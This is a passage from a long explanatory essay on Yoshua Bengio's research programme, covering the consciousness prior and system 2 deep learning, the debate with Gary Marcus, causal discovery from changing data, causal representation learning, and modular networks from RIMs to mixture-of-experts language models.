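Bengio added a reason why such a narrow workspace might be useful. If each piece of knowledge links only a few variables, each step of reasoning needs only those few, so a small workspace loses little. Goyal and Bengio also argue that a shared channel pushes the processors towards a common format. The message "there is a fire" may come from smell or sight, and the part of the brain that plans an escape should be able to use either. They suggest that evolution may have enforced sparse knowledge by limiting working memory. This is speculation, and evidence for the workspace theory would not by itself show that knowledge is sparse.

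Researchers are still building on the theory. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a 2026 project that added an explicit workspace to pretrained language models. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), which cites the consciousness prior, presents a causal protocol for testing whether a language model computes through a workspace.

### From one prior to a list

Ten days after the date on the revision, Bengio gave a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In his slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he asked whether it was enough to "just grow datasets, model sizes, computer speed". He labelled system 1 "current DL" (deep learning) and system 2 "future DL". In his abstract (NeurIPS, 2019), he described attention as a key ingredient for system 2 and named the consciousness prior, which documents the link between the 2017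 paper and the wider programme.

He most wanted to fix deep learning's weakness in out-of-distribution generalization, the ability to cope with data unlike the training data. People often manage this by recombining concepts they already have. One of his examples was escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, which a person can think of without ever having seen it done.

The keynote ended with five hypotheses about how conscious processing helps. Two months later, at a conference in New York, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020) added a sixth, about short causal chains. Goyal and Bengio developed the six hypotheses into a longer list of inductive biases.

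| Proposed assumption | Reason |
|---|---|
| High-level variables correspond to words or short phrases | People can report conscious thoughts, so language is a clue to which variables a network should learn |
| These variables are causes and effects, linked by separate mechanisms | Sentences tend to describe agents, actions and objects, and if one mechanism changes the learner can leave the rest alone |
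| Changes in the data start with one or a few variables or mechanisms | Any action takes place at a particular time and place, and people can often explain a change in one sentence |
| Some facts are stable and others change, so learning needs several speeds | A learner can study stable facts for a lifetime but must pick up new circumstances quickly |
| The factor graph is sparse | A sentence relates very few concepts and can still make a strong prediction |
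| Rules apply to many instances | "A hungry person looks for food" covers people the learner has never met |
| The causal chains that matter are short | People can keep only a few events in mind, and a learner can trace an outcome to a distant cause more easily when few steps separate them |
| Expectations and goals combine with sensory input at every level | Expectations help most when the input is poor, as when someone walks into a dark room |

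Bengio's group explored the causal assumptions by studying how models adapt when the data change, and the idea of separate mechanisms by building networks from modules.

Goyal and Bengio illustrate the two systems with a drive home from work. The driver can chat with a passenger on the usual route, but has to stop talking and think at an unexpected roadblock. They suggest that the two systems may differ partly in how they do inference. A model such as a factor graph can be used to answer almost any question about its variables, but slowly, while a network trained for amortized inference is faster but less flexible. They argue that the brain moves skills from the slow system to the fast one with practice, as when a language learner stops consulting the grammar rules.

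This comes closer to Scientist AI than the 2017 equations do, because the Predictor also has a fast and a slow way of answering. A later revision of Goyal and Bengio's paper cites a 2022 work by Deleu and colleagues that *AI Scientists* also cites. The paper's conclusion mentions learning a Bayesian posterior over neural networks as another way to narrow the gap with human thinking.

### Is scale enough?

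Goyal and Bengio wrote that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient" without additional inductive biases. They started from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner can generalize only if it prefers some solutions to others. But the theorem does not show that existing networks have the wrong preferences or too few of them. Goyal and Bengio listed attention and deep layers among the useful biases that networks already have.

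They also described inductive biases as "training data in disguise", and accepted that more data can make up for weak biases and that even good ones may help less when the dataset is very large. Their conclusion named scaling as another possible route to human-level cognition. Their claim about scale was a prediction with some support from small experiments, since they did not compare a larger standard network with one that had all the proposed biases. They said that combining the biases efficiently in one system was still an open problem.

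Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, debated Bengio at Mila on 23 December 2019. The event page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists the consciousness prior and the NeurIPS keynote among Bengio's recommended readings. A year later, in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether big data and deep learning alone could lead to artificial general intelligence. Neither man thought scaling up existing methods would be enough. According to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and disagreed more about terminology and history.

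Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrated his position with a simple task in which a network must copy binary numbers; for example, 1010 should give 1010. All the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, the trained network typically outputs 1110. In a standard network each output digit has its own weights, and the weights for the last digit were trained only to produce 0. What the network learned about copying the other digits does not carry over to the last one.

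A person sees the rule at once, which Marcus attributed to symbol manipulation, using operations that apply to a variable whatever its value. He cited his own 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants recognised the pattern of "la ta ta" in syllables they had not heard during training. He wanted AI to combine such operations with deep learning and to add large stores of knowledge, explicit reasoning and detailed internal models of the world. He was sympathetic to Bengio's work on causes and modules but doubted that it would be enough.

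Bengio also wanted networks to handle variables and references, and Marcus noted with approval that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name. But in the 2019 revision Bengio warned that simply placing symbolic logic on top of a deep network could lose the network's ability to handle uncertainty and context, and to generalize from one concept to similar ones. A network that applies the same small set of weights to every digit would learn to copy the last one too, so the copying task does not show that explicit symbols are necessary. It does show that some structure has to be shared across variables, as Goyal and Bengio's assumption about general rules also requires.

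### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised one model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked solutions to imitate. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. By comparison, when Marcus tested OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 by describing six frogs on a log, of which two leave while three join, it gave the new total as seventeen instead of seven.

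Supporters of scale can point out that these models still use the transformer, a general-purpose design from 2017 based on attention. Their designers did not have to build in a sparse factor graph or a separate logic engine. This fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods exploiting computing power win in the end. Marcus quoted this lesson to dispute it. However, the improvement did not come from size alone, because developers also added a new stage of training and let the models do much more computation before answering.

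A chain of thought can also be read in terms of Bengio's programme. It is slow, sequential and verbal, like system 2. Each sentence involves a few concepts and, once written, is available to all later computation, much like an item in the global workspace. Rewarding correct final answers also trains the model to choose useful intermediate thoughts, and in 2017 Bengio had pointed to reward as a way to train attention. But this resemblance was noticed after the fact, and although the sentences may be sparse, the network that produces them can attend to thousands of words at once.

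Marcus can argue that the models succeed by manipulating symbols, especially when they write and run programs or use software to check proofs. He made a similar argument earlier, after an essay in Noema reported that many deep-learning researchers believed their networks were already reasoning symbolically and would get better at it. He replied in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that a system which learns to use symbols is still a hybrid. By that definition, almost any success at reasoning would count in his favour.

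In his 2020 essay, he made the riskier prediction that systems which do not reason over detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". To defend that now, he would have to say that reasoning models have acquired such internal models. But they would have acquired them mostly through training, whereas he had argued for a more fundamental change of approach.

The need for an extra stage of training supports a weak form of Goyal and Bengio's claim, that predicting text with ever larger models would not be enough. The record of 2025 and 2026 counts heavily against a strong form, that designers would have to build the listed biases into their networks before AI could reason well. That record is strongest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and practice problems are plentiful. Bengio's programme also aimed to help a learner work out, from only a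 few examples, what has changed in the world. The rules of arithmetic never change, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about that ability.

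## Can changes in data reveal what causes what?

Data gathered under fixed conditions generally cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A. In the doctor's figures from earlier, 10% of patients have pneumonia and 80% of those have crackles, so 8% of all patients have both. Starting from the crackles gives the same 8%, because 17% of patients have crackles and 47% of those have pneumonia. A model in which crackles cause pneumonia therefore fits the records exactly as well as the correct one.

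Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, showed this for any two variables with a finite number of values. Suppose there are n records. In n_i of them A has the value i, in n_j of them B has the value j, and in n_ij of them both hold. The best estimate of the joint probability is then:

- if A causes B: (n_i / n) × (n_ij / n_i) = n_ij / n
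- if B causes A: (n_j / n) × (n_ij / n_j) = n_ij / n

More records of the same kind do not help, since the two results are always equal.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) reviews some exceptions. If the effect is a function of the cause, plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually will not fit in the opposite direction, though it will if the function is a straight line and the noise follows a bell curve. With three or more variables, patterns of independence can reveal the direction of some causal arrows, but the chain A → B → C produces the same pattern as its reverse. The noise-based methods rely on assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, whereas Bengio's group relied on an assumption about how the world changes.

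### What stays the same when conditions change

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of the doctor's patients who have pneumonia from 10% to 30%. The disease still produces crackles in the same way.

| Model | Probability | Before | During the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia causes crackles | pneumonia | 10% | 30% |
| | crackles, given pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| | crackles, given bronchitis | 10% | 10% |
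| Crackles cause pneumonia | crackles | 17% | 31% |
| | pneumonia, given crackles | 47% | 77% |
| | pneumonia, given no crackles | 2% | 9% |

One number changes in the correct model and all three change in the reversed one. Schölkopf and colleagues assume more generally that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few causal mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In their example, Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low weather stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. They trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

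Bengio and colleagues justified the assumption in 2019 by pointing out that a person or machine can seldom influence many variables at once. That is plausible for deliberate actions, but less so for large disruptions. A pandemic can simultaneously change who falls ill, what symptoms they have and how doctors record those symptoms.

### Measuring how fast a model adapts

The 2019 method starts with two models of the same data. One calculates P(A) × P(B|A) and the other P(B) × P(A|B). Each of the four parts has its own parameters, which the program trains on plentiful data until both models fit. Then P(A) changes. The models adjust their parameters after each new example, and the correct model should recover sooner.

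The argument for this rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the zero-gradient proposition. The gradient is the adjustment to each parameter that results from an example. The proposition states that a part of the model needs no adjustment on average if it has the right direct causes as inputs, training estimated it perfectly, and the mechanism it describes did not change. In the outbreak, for instance, the model already puts the chance of crackles, given pneumonia, at 80%. Each pneumonia patient with crackles raises that estimate a little and each one without lowers it, but these changes cancel out because the true figure is still 80%.

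Suppose A and B can each take ten values. P(A) then consists of ten probabilities that add up to one, so it has 9 free parameters. P(B|A) is a table of ten rows with 9 free parameters each, or 90 in total. After a change in P(A), the correct model has to re-estimate only 9 parameters, while the wrong model has to re-estimate both of its parts, or 99 parameters. For N values, the figures are N − 1 and N² − 1. Bengio and colleagues argued that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in line with the number of parameters it must learn.

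They tested the ten-value case on 100 randomly generated starting distributions, each with 100 random changes to the cause, for 10,000 runs in all. The correct model typically adapted faster, with the largest advantage over the first 10 to 20 examples. The gap then closed because both models fit again once they had enough new data. A learner therefore gains more from many brief episodes of change than from a single long episode.

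To turn this difference in speed into something a program can learn from, the method stores a number γ and converts it into a belief between 0 and 1 that A causes B, σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ). After each episode it adjusts γ to reduce this quantity:

R = −log [σ(γ) × L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) × L(B→A)]

L is the product of the probabilities that a model gave to the new examples, each calculated with the parameters it had at that point. A model that adapts quickly gets a higher L. The gradient turns out to be simple:

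dR/dγ = σ(γ) − P(A→B | new data)

The last term is the posterior from Bayes' rule, with the current belief as the prior, so each step moves the belief towards the posterior. If the belief is 50% and the new data are eight times as probable under A→B, the posterior is 89%, so the belief rises. In the experiments it rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 episodes, whether each variable had ten possible values or a hundred.

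Bengio and colleagues also tested the method when the learner received only two mixtures of A and B, produced by rotating the pair by 45 degrees, instead of the variables themselves. The learner trained a rotation along with γ and converged to one of the two angles that undo the mixing. The researchers described this as the simplest possible case, since the learner had only one angle to find.

The paper cites the consciousness prior, which implies that a causal graph has few arrows. It distinguishes this from the new assumption behind the meta-transfer objective, that few mechanisms change at a time.

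### When the effect changes instead

Bengio and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that only the cause changed in these experiments, and noted in the main text that the advantage would be smaller if P(B|A) changed instead. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2021), which Bengio co-authored, found that the advantage can vanish or even reverse.

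Le Priol and colleagues called the parameter-counting argument "not rigorous", because the standard guarantees for this kind of training typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. This distance is measured by the squared distance between the parameters' old values and the best new ones. For variables with K values, they proved that a change to the cause leaves the wrong model at least K times as far from its target as the correct one. The proof gave the original finding a firmer basis.

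Changes to the effect can favour either model. Suppose the doctor's stethoscope develops a fault and crackles at random, whatever the patient has. Every row of P(B|A) then changes in the correct model, while P(B) and every row of P(A|B) change in the reversed model. With ten values, that is 90 parameters against 99, so the correct model still has slightly fewer to update. But the number of parameters doesn't determine which model is closer to its target. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the correct model is closer only if the new distribution of B lies within a certain range of a point determined by the old distribution.

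They then ran simulations with 20 values per variable. When they generated the starting distributions as in the 2019 paper, the wrong model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The correct model had a bigger advantage after changes to the cause, so it still did better on an even mix of the two kinds of change. This way of generating distributions also tends to make the effect's values more evenly spread than the cause's, which reveals the causal direction before anything changes. With a method that removes this clue, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

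Bengio and colleagues proved that the program's belief in a causal direction converges to 0 or 1, depending on which model has the higher average log-likelihood over the episodes. If most changes are to the effect rather than the cause, the objective could therefore make the belief converge on the wrong direction.

Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, made the method faster but left this weakness in place, since their version also assumes that P(B|A) stays fixed. They skipped the adaptation and measured how much worse each trained model predicted the changed data. In one test, this found the right direction every time after 3 steps, compared with 33 for the 2019 method.

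### Guessing which variable changed

A better solution was already available. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, had dropped adaptation speed as the test and added a step in which the program guesses what changed. Bengio was the senior author. The 2019 meta-transfer method considered every possible set of causes for each variable, which is feasible only for very small graphs. Ke's method instead keeps a separate belief about each possible arrow and repeats three phases:

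1. It draws graphs at random according to its current beliefs. For each variable, it trains a small network to predict that variable from its supposed causes, using data from normal conditions.
2. Something outside the program's control changes one variable's mechanism. The program finds the variable whose predictions have worsened most and assumes that this is the one. It then scores a new batch of graphs on how well they predict all the other variables. After the scoring, the changed mechanism returns to normal.
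3. The program strengthens its belief in the arrows that appear in high-scoring graphs.

Leaving the changed variable out of the score deals with the objection about effects. Suppose A causes B and B's mechanism has changed. The correct graph is then scored only on P(A), which is unchanged, while the reversed graph is scored on P(A|B), which has changed. If A has changed instead, the correct graph is scored on P(B|A), which still holds, and the reversed graph on P(B), which has shifted along with A. The correct graph scores better in both cases, as long as the program has correctly guessed which variable changed. Le Priol and colleagues themselves suggested this as a possible remedy.

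The guess about which variable had been changed was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight, compared with 33% and 12.5% by chance. On simulated data from 13 variables arranged in a chain or a tree, Ke and colleagues recovered every arrow. When all 13 variables were connected to one another, their method made 7 errors among 78 arrows, while the best competing method made 16. On a well-known network of 11 signalling molecules in human cells, it made 6 errors, against 17 for the best competing method. It also filled in missing arrows in larger graphs, finding 45 of 50 in a 48-variable model of barley farming.

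These tests assumed that the learner observes every variable and that only one mechanism changes at a time. Ke and colleagues also had no proof that unknown interventions are enough to identify the true graph. As in the alarm example, separate beliefs about each arrow cannot represent that two arrows are alternatives, such as A → B or B → A but never both. Ke and colleagues added a penalty to discourage having both arrows. Deleu, the second author of the meta-transfer paper, later used GFlowNets to sample whole graphs instead.

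### Finding the variables themselves

Apart from the rotation experiment, all this work started with variables that somebody had already chosen. A camera records only pixels, so a variable such as "the position of the cube" has to be worked out from them. Schölkopf, Ke, Bengio and four colleagues made learning such variables from raw data the central aim of causal representation learning.

Schölkopf and colleagues hoped that a program could find causes by looking for a description of the data in which changes are sparse. If a robot's finger pushes a cube off a table, a description in terms of objects changes in only a few places: the finger moves and the cube falls. In an image of the scene, thousands of pixels change, and a shift in lighting may change all of them. They acknowledged that researchers did not agree on which features of data reveal causes, and that even well-understood cases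 often lacked practical algorithms.

Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it works with sentences, in which words such as "pneumonia" already name the variables. It must still infer which variables cause which.

### What it takes to recover hidden causes

The task is impossible without further assumptions, because infinitely many sets of hidden variables could have produced the same data. Researchers therefore look for conditions under which the hidden variables are identifiable. By the usual standard, described in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), each learned variable must correspond to exactly one real variable, though the order and units may differ. By a weaker standard, a model only has to recover the right groups of variables.

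Bengio co-authored one of the early theorems. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, considered images of balls in a box, where the hidden variables are the balls' coordinates. They assumed that each pixel is a polynomial function of the coordinates (a sum of powers and products), and that different coordinates always give different images. An autoencoder that reconstructs the images with a polynomial of the same degree must then learn variables that are weighted sums of the true ones, plus a constant. With two coordinates, a learned variable has this form:

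learned = a × z₁ + e × z₂ + b

The coordinates are still mixed together. Suppose an experimenter fixes z₂ at some unknown value and takes many more pictures while z₁ varies. One of the program's learned variables must stay constant across all these pictures. Because z₁ varies, this is possible only if a is zero, so that learned variable is z₂ in different units. Repeating the experiment for each coordinate recovers them all. The proof needs no assumption about how the balls influence each other. If the pixels are not polynomial functions of the coordinates, recovery is only approximate and one intervention per variable is no longer enough.

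*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2023 result for the simplest setting, where all the relationships are linear and each experiment cuts a single hidden variable off from its usual causes. In that setting, one experiment per hidden variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. This is a demanding requirement for a model of the world with thousands of variables.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) showed that far fewer experiments are enough if each one changes several variables at once, even if the learner doesn't know which ones. For any two variables, there must be an experiment that changes the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Four experiments can achieve this for six variables, if each variable changes in a different pair of experiments. By the same reasoning, 13 experiments can be enough for a thousand variables. The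 theorem also requires data from normal conditions and a particular kind of variation in the noise. For linear systems, it guarantees that the learner can recover the variables, the graph and the list of what changed in each experiment. Ke and colleagues lacked this kind of guarantee. Lee and colleagues also calculated how the errors shrink as the amount of data grows. Few earlier papers had done so, because most theorems in the field assume unlimited data.

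In real images, the pixels do not depend linearly on the hidden variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows the hidden variables to produce the data through almost any smooth function that loses no information. Changes between environments may affect several variables at once, and they may alter how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence. The paper proves that the whole causal graph is recoverable under these conditions, which earlier work had not achieved. The proof requires many different environments, at least 13 if three variables form a chain and at least 48 if ten do. It also assumes that the noise in each variable's mechanism takes a particular form.

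Even then, some of the variables remain mixed with others. Suppose the severity of an infection affects a patient's temperature, and temperature affects nothing else in the model. The variable that the program learns for temperature may then be a blend of temperature and severity. Ng and colleagues can guarantee that the program finds the arrow between the two, but not that it measures temperature separately from severity.

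Other assumptions can take the place of experiments. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that data from a single set of conditions can be enough, apart from some unavoidable ambiguities, if the hidden variables are discrete and each observation depends on only a few of them. This could suit Scientist AI, which has many true-or-false hidden variables. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review from October 2026, concludes from work on changing environments that, in general, changes can reveal both the variables and the relationships between them, provided the model restricts what can change.

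### A test with real images

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that satisfy their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. The device is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera and light sensors, and two rotating polarizing filters in between. Five settings control the camera image: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters chose the settings, so they knew what the methods should recover. An ordinary network trained with labelled examples could read all five settings from the images, which shows that the images contained the necessary information.

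Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families, and none recovered the five causes consistently. They gave 60,000 images to one method, which was designed for data with an intervention on each variable. On a simulated version of the tunnel, the method's learned variables had a correlation of 0.89 with the true settings, where 1 is perfect. On the real images the correlation was 0.29, and the method produced a very different causal graph each time it ran. They attribute the drop to noise from the lamp and camera, which violates the method's assumption that the hidden causes determine every pixel exactly. The other two methods performed poorly even on the simulated data.

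## Did networks built from separate modules learn separate mechanisms?

Bengio's group also tried to build the separation between causal mechanisms into the network itself by dividing it into modules that work mostly on their own. If each module learned one mechanism, and only a few mechanisms changed at a time, the network could adapt by retraining only a few modules.

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) argued in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* that an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, would struggle to find such divisions by itself. To keep k unrelated processes apart, it would have to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of the connections in its memory to exactly zero, which is 90% for ten processes. Bengio and Schölkopf jointly supervised the work. The paper's network design has the same name as the paper, usually shortened to RIMs.

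### Specialising through competition

The idea of competing modules in RIMs came from *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017). The paper distorted images of handwritten digits in ten ways: shifts in eight directions, inverted contrast and added noise. Ten small networks, called experts, each produced a restored version of every image, and another network scored how much each result looked like a normal digit. Only the expert with the highest score learned from that image. Learning to remove noise does not help an expert undo a shift, so an expert that starts to score highest on noisy images tends to win more of them and lose the others.

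In 7 of 10 runs, every expert learned to undo exactly one distortion. In the other three, one expert handled two distortions and another handled none. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, which they had never seen in training. But these results depended on first training each expert to copy its input unchanged. When the experts started from random weights, only 1 of 10 new runs went reasonably well. One expert could win many kinds of image early on, which made it hard for the others to catch up. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) argues that competition is not enough and adds a step that pushes the experts' outputs apart.

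### How RIMs work

Each module in a RIMs network has its own memory and its own weights. At every time step, the network does the following:

1. Each module divides its attention between the parts of the input and a blank element made up of zeros.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the blank become active.
3. Each active module updates its memory using its own weights. The inactive modules keep theirs unchanged.
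4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second round of attention.

The attention in the first step follows the standard formula:

shares = softmax(q × Kᵀ / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers calculated from the module's memory, and K holds a similar list for each part of the input and for the blank. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose four of a network's six modules may be active, and the six give the blank 10%, 20%, 35%, 40%, 70% and 90% of their attention. Only the first four update.

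Goyal and colleagues had in mind systems such as bouncing balls. Each ball moves independently most of the time, so a module could track one ball by itself and would need to exchange information with other modules mainly when balls collide. The researchers cited the consciousness prior as a motivation for this sparse communication and wrote that their results helped to validate the prior.

### Tests outside the training conditions

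In one test, a network had to read ten digits, wait through a run of blank inputs and then reproduce the digits. The run lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in testing. In another test, the network learned to classify handwritten digits from 14-by-14-pixel images, read one pixel at a time, and then had to classify larger images. The models used for comparison included the LSTM (long short-term memory, a standard recurrent network), the transformer and the relational memory core, a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information at every step.

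| Network | Copying error after the longer gap | Accuracy at 16×16 pixels | At 19×19 | At 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 0.00 | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core | 0.13 | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

RIMs had a large advantage on the 19-by-19 images, but that advantage depended on how many modules could be active. With five of the six active instead of four, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 43.1%, below the transformer's. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

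Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an expert controlling a simulated running robot, then added noise to the robot's joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. With three of six modules active, the RIMs' reward fell from 5,300 to 3,800, but with all six active it fell from 5,500 to 2,700. This suggests that limiting the number of active modules made the network more robust. On Atari games, replacing an LSTM with RIMs raised the score in Demon Attack from about 26,000 to 230,000 and lowered it in Kangaroo from 13,000 to 1,800.

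Better scores do not show that each module learned a mechanism. In the copying task, a version with only one module had an error of 0.2 after the longer gap, far closer to the full design's error than to the LSTM's. A single module cannot divide the work, so much of the improvement over the LSTM probably came from other parts of the design, such as attention.

The most direct check used four bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues gave each of six modules one horizontal strip of the image and allowed four to be active. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained balls. Later this match weakened, even as the predictions improved. The researchers suggested that the network no longer needed constant input about the balls because their movement was predictable. If so, which modules are active is a poor sign of what each has learned. Even a perfect match would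 have shown only that the modules track objects, not that they learn separate causal mechanisms, because all four balls obey the same laws of motion.

### A shared workspace with few slots

In RIMs, any active module can read from any other. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these direct exchanges with a small shared memory modelled on global workspace theory. At each step, the modules compete through attention to write into a few memory slots, and the network then broadcasts their contents to every module. Bengio was again the senior author.

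The workspace's limited size was meant to make the modules specialise and keep them coordinated. Only important information should get through, such as an alert about a child in the street when the network is driving a car, and sharing one channel should push the modules towards a common format. The workspace also needs less computation. If 100 modules all read from one another, each step takes 10,000 comparisons, while writing to and reading from five slots takes 1,000.

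Goyal and colleagues used the bouncing balls to test the effect of the limit, starting from an earlier modular network called SCOFF. The score below measures how well the network kept different balls in separate parts of its memory, with 1 being perfect.

| Workspace | Separation of the balls |
|---|---|
| None (direct exchanges) | 0.28 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 |
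| 10 slots | 0.35 |

Performance fell between eight and ten slots, which supports the claim that a narrow channel helps. But a workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, so a designer has to find the right size for each problem. In another experiment, a network drew four handwritten digits side by side. Without the workspace, one module was active for every pixel. With it, one module covered the middle of the digits and two others covered different parts of the background. On a video task that required tracking a hidden object, the network with a workspace reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

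### Measuring specialisation directly

With real data, nobody knows the true mechanisms, so it is hard to tell whether the modules have learned them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from known rules and labelled each example with the rule that applied. Given the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, the right answer might be 3 if the label meant "add" and 2 if it meant "multiply". The actual rules were mostly different weighted sums of the inputs. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as rules.

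The researchers compared four designs:

- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the label.
- **Modular:** each module gives an answer and a confidence score, and the network averages the answers using the scores as weights.
- **Modular-op:** the weights depend only on the label, so the numbers cannot distract the network when it chooses a module.
- **GT-Modular:** the researchers assign each rule to its own module. (GT stands for "ground truth".)

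They trained about 20,000 models, varying the type of network, its size and the number of rules. Besides accuracy, they measured collapse, which means that some modules go unused, and specialisation, which means that different modules handle different rules. Two of their measures, for R equally common rules, are:

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

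I(module; rule) is the mutual information, or how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule. With four rules and four modules, the measures give these results:

| Division of work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

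In the middle row, knowing which module is active identifies the rule half the time and narrows it down to two otherwise, which gives an average of 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. The last row shows that both measures are necessary, because a network can use all its modules equally without any of them specialising.

The networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually outperformed the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. Their modules specialised more than they would have under random assignment, but were still far from handling one rule each. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing the module based only on the label helped a little but did not solve the problem.

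The modular networks could represent the perfect division of work, but training failed to find it, even with simple rules, unlimited data, a label that identified the rule and the right number of modules. A network learning from video has none of these advantages. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need additional inductive biases to specialise properly. Their study did not test RIMs directly, because their networks averaged the answers of all the modules instead of letting only a few update. It still weakens the inference that modules have specialised if the network performs well, and much of the case for RIMs relied on that inference.

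Later studies suggest that extra constraints during training can help modules specialize. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that, on artificial tasks built from several functions, separate modules learned the component functions, except for their scale. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), one training objective concentrates each input on a few modules, and another encourages different inputs to use different modules. The modules came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles.

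### Experts in large language models

Many large language models now use a related design called a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the many expert networks in a layer. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation, but it also provides evidence about specialisation on a far larger scale than RIMs did.

Researchers disagree about what these experts learn. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, concluded that they specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes an expert that was dominant in a set of features, about 87% of which related to the programming language Java. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that each expert covers a mixture of unrelated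 topics. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in another open model, OLMoE. Unrelated topics may share an expert because they rarely occur together and so do not interfere with each other.

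Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that the router merely reflects how the rest of the model represents the text, since tokens with similar representations go to similar experts. They examined many models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of the most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to two different problems. If each expert carried out one step of mathematical reasoning, solutions to the same problem should have shared more experts.

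Training can change how modules specialise. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that a standard model's routing grouped tokens by surface features, such as prepositions or definite articles. They then trained a model that had to route all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. This model grouped tokens by subject instead, such as health or US politics. When the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 points for the standard model. This fits the conclusion of Mittal and colleagues that modules specialise usefully when something beyond the basic task encourages them to.

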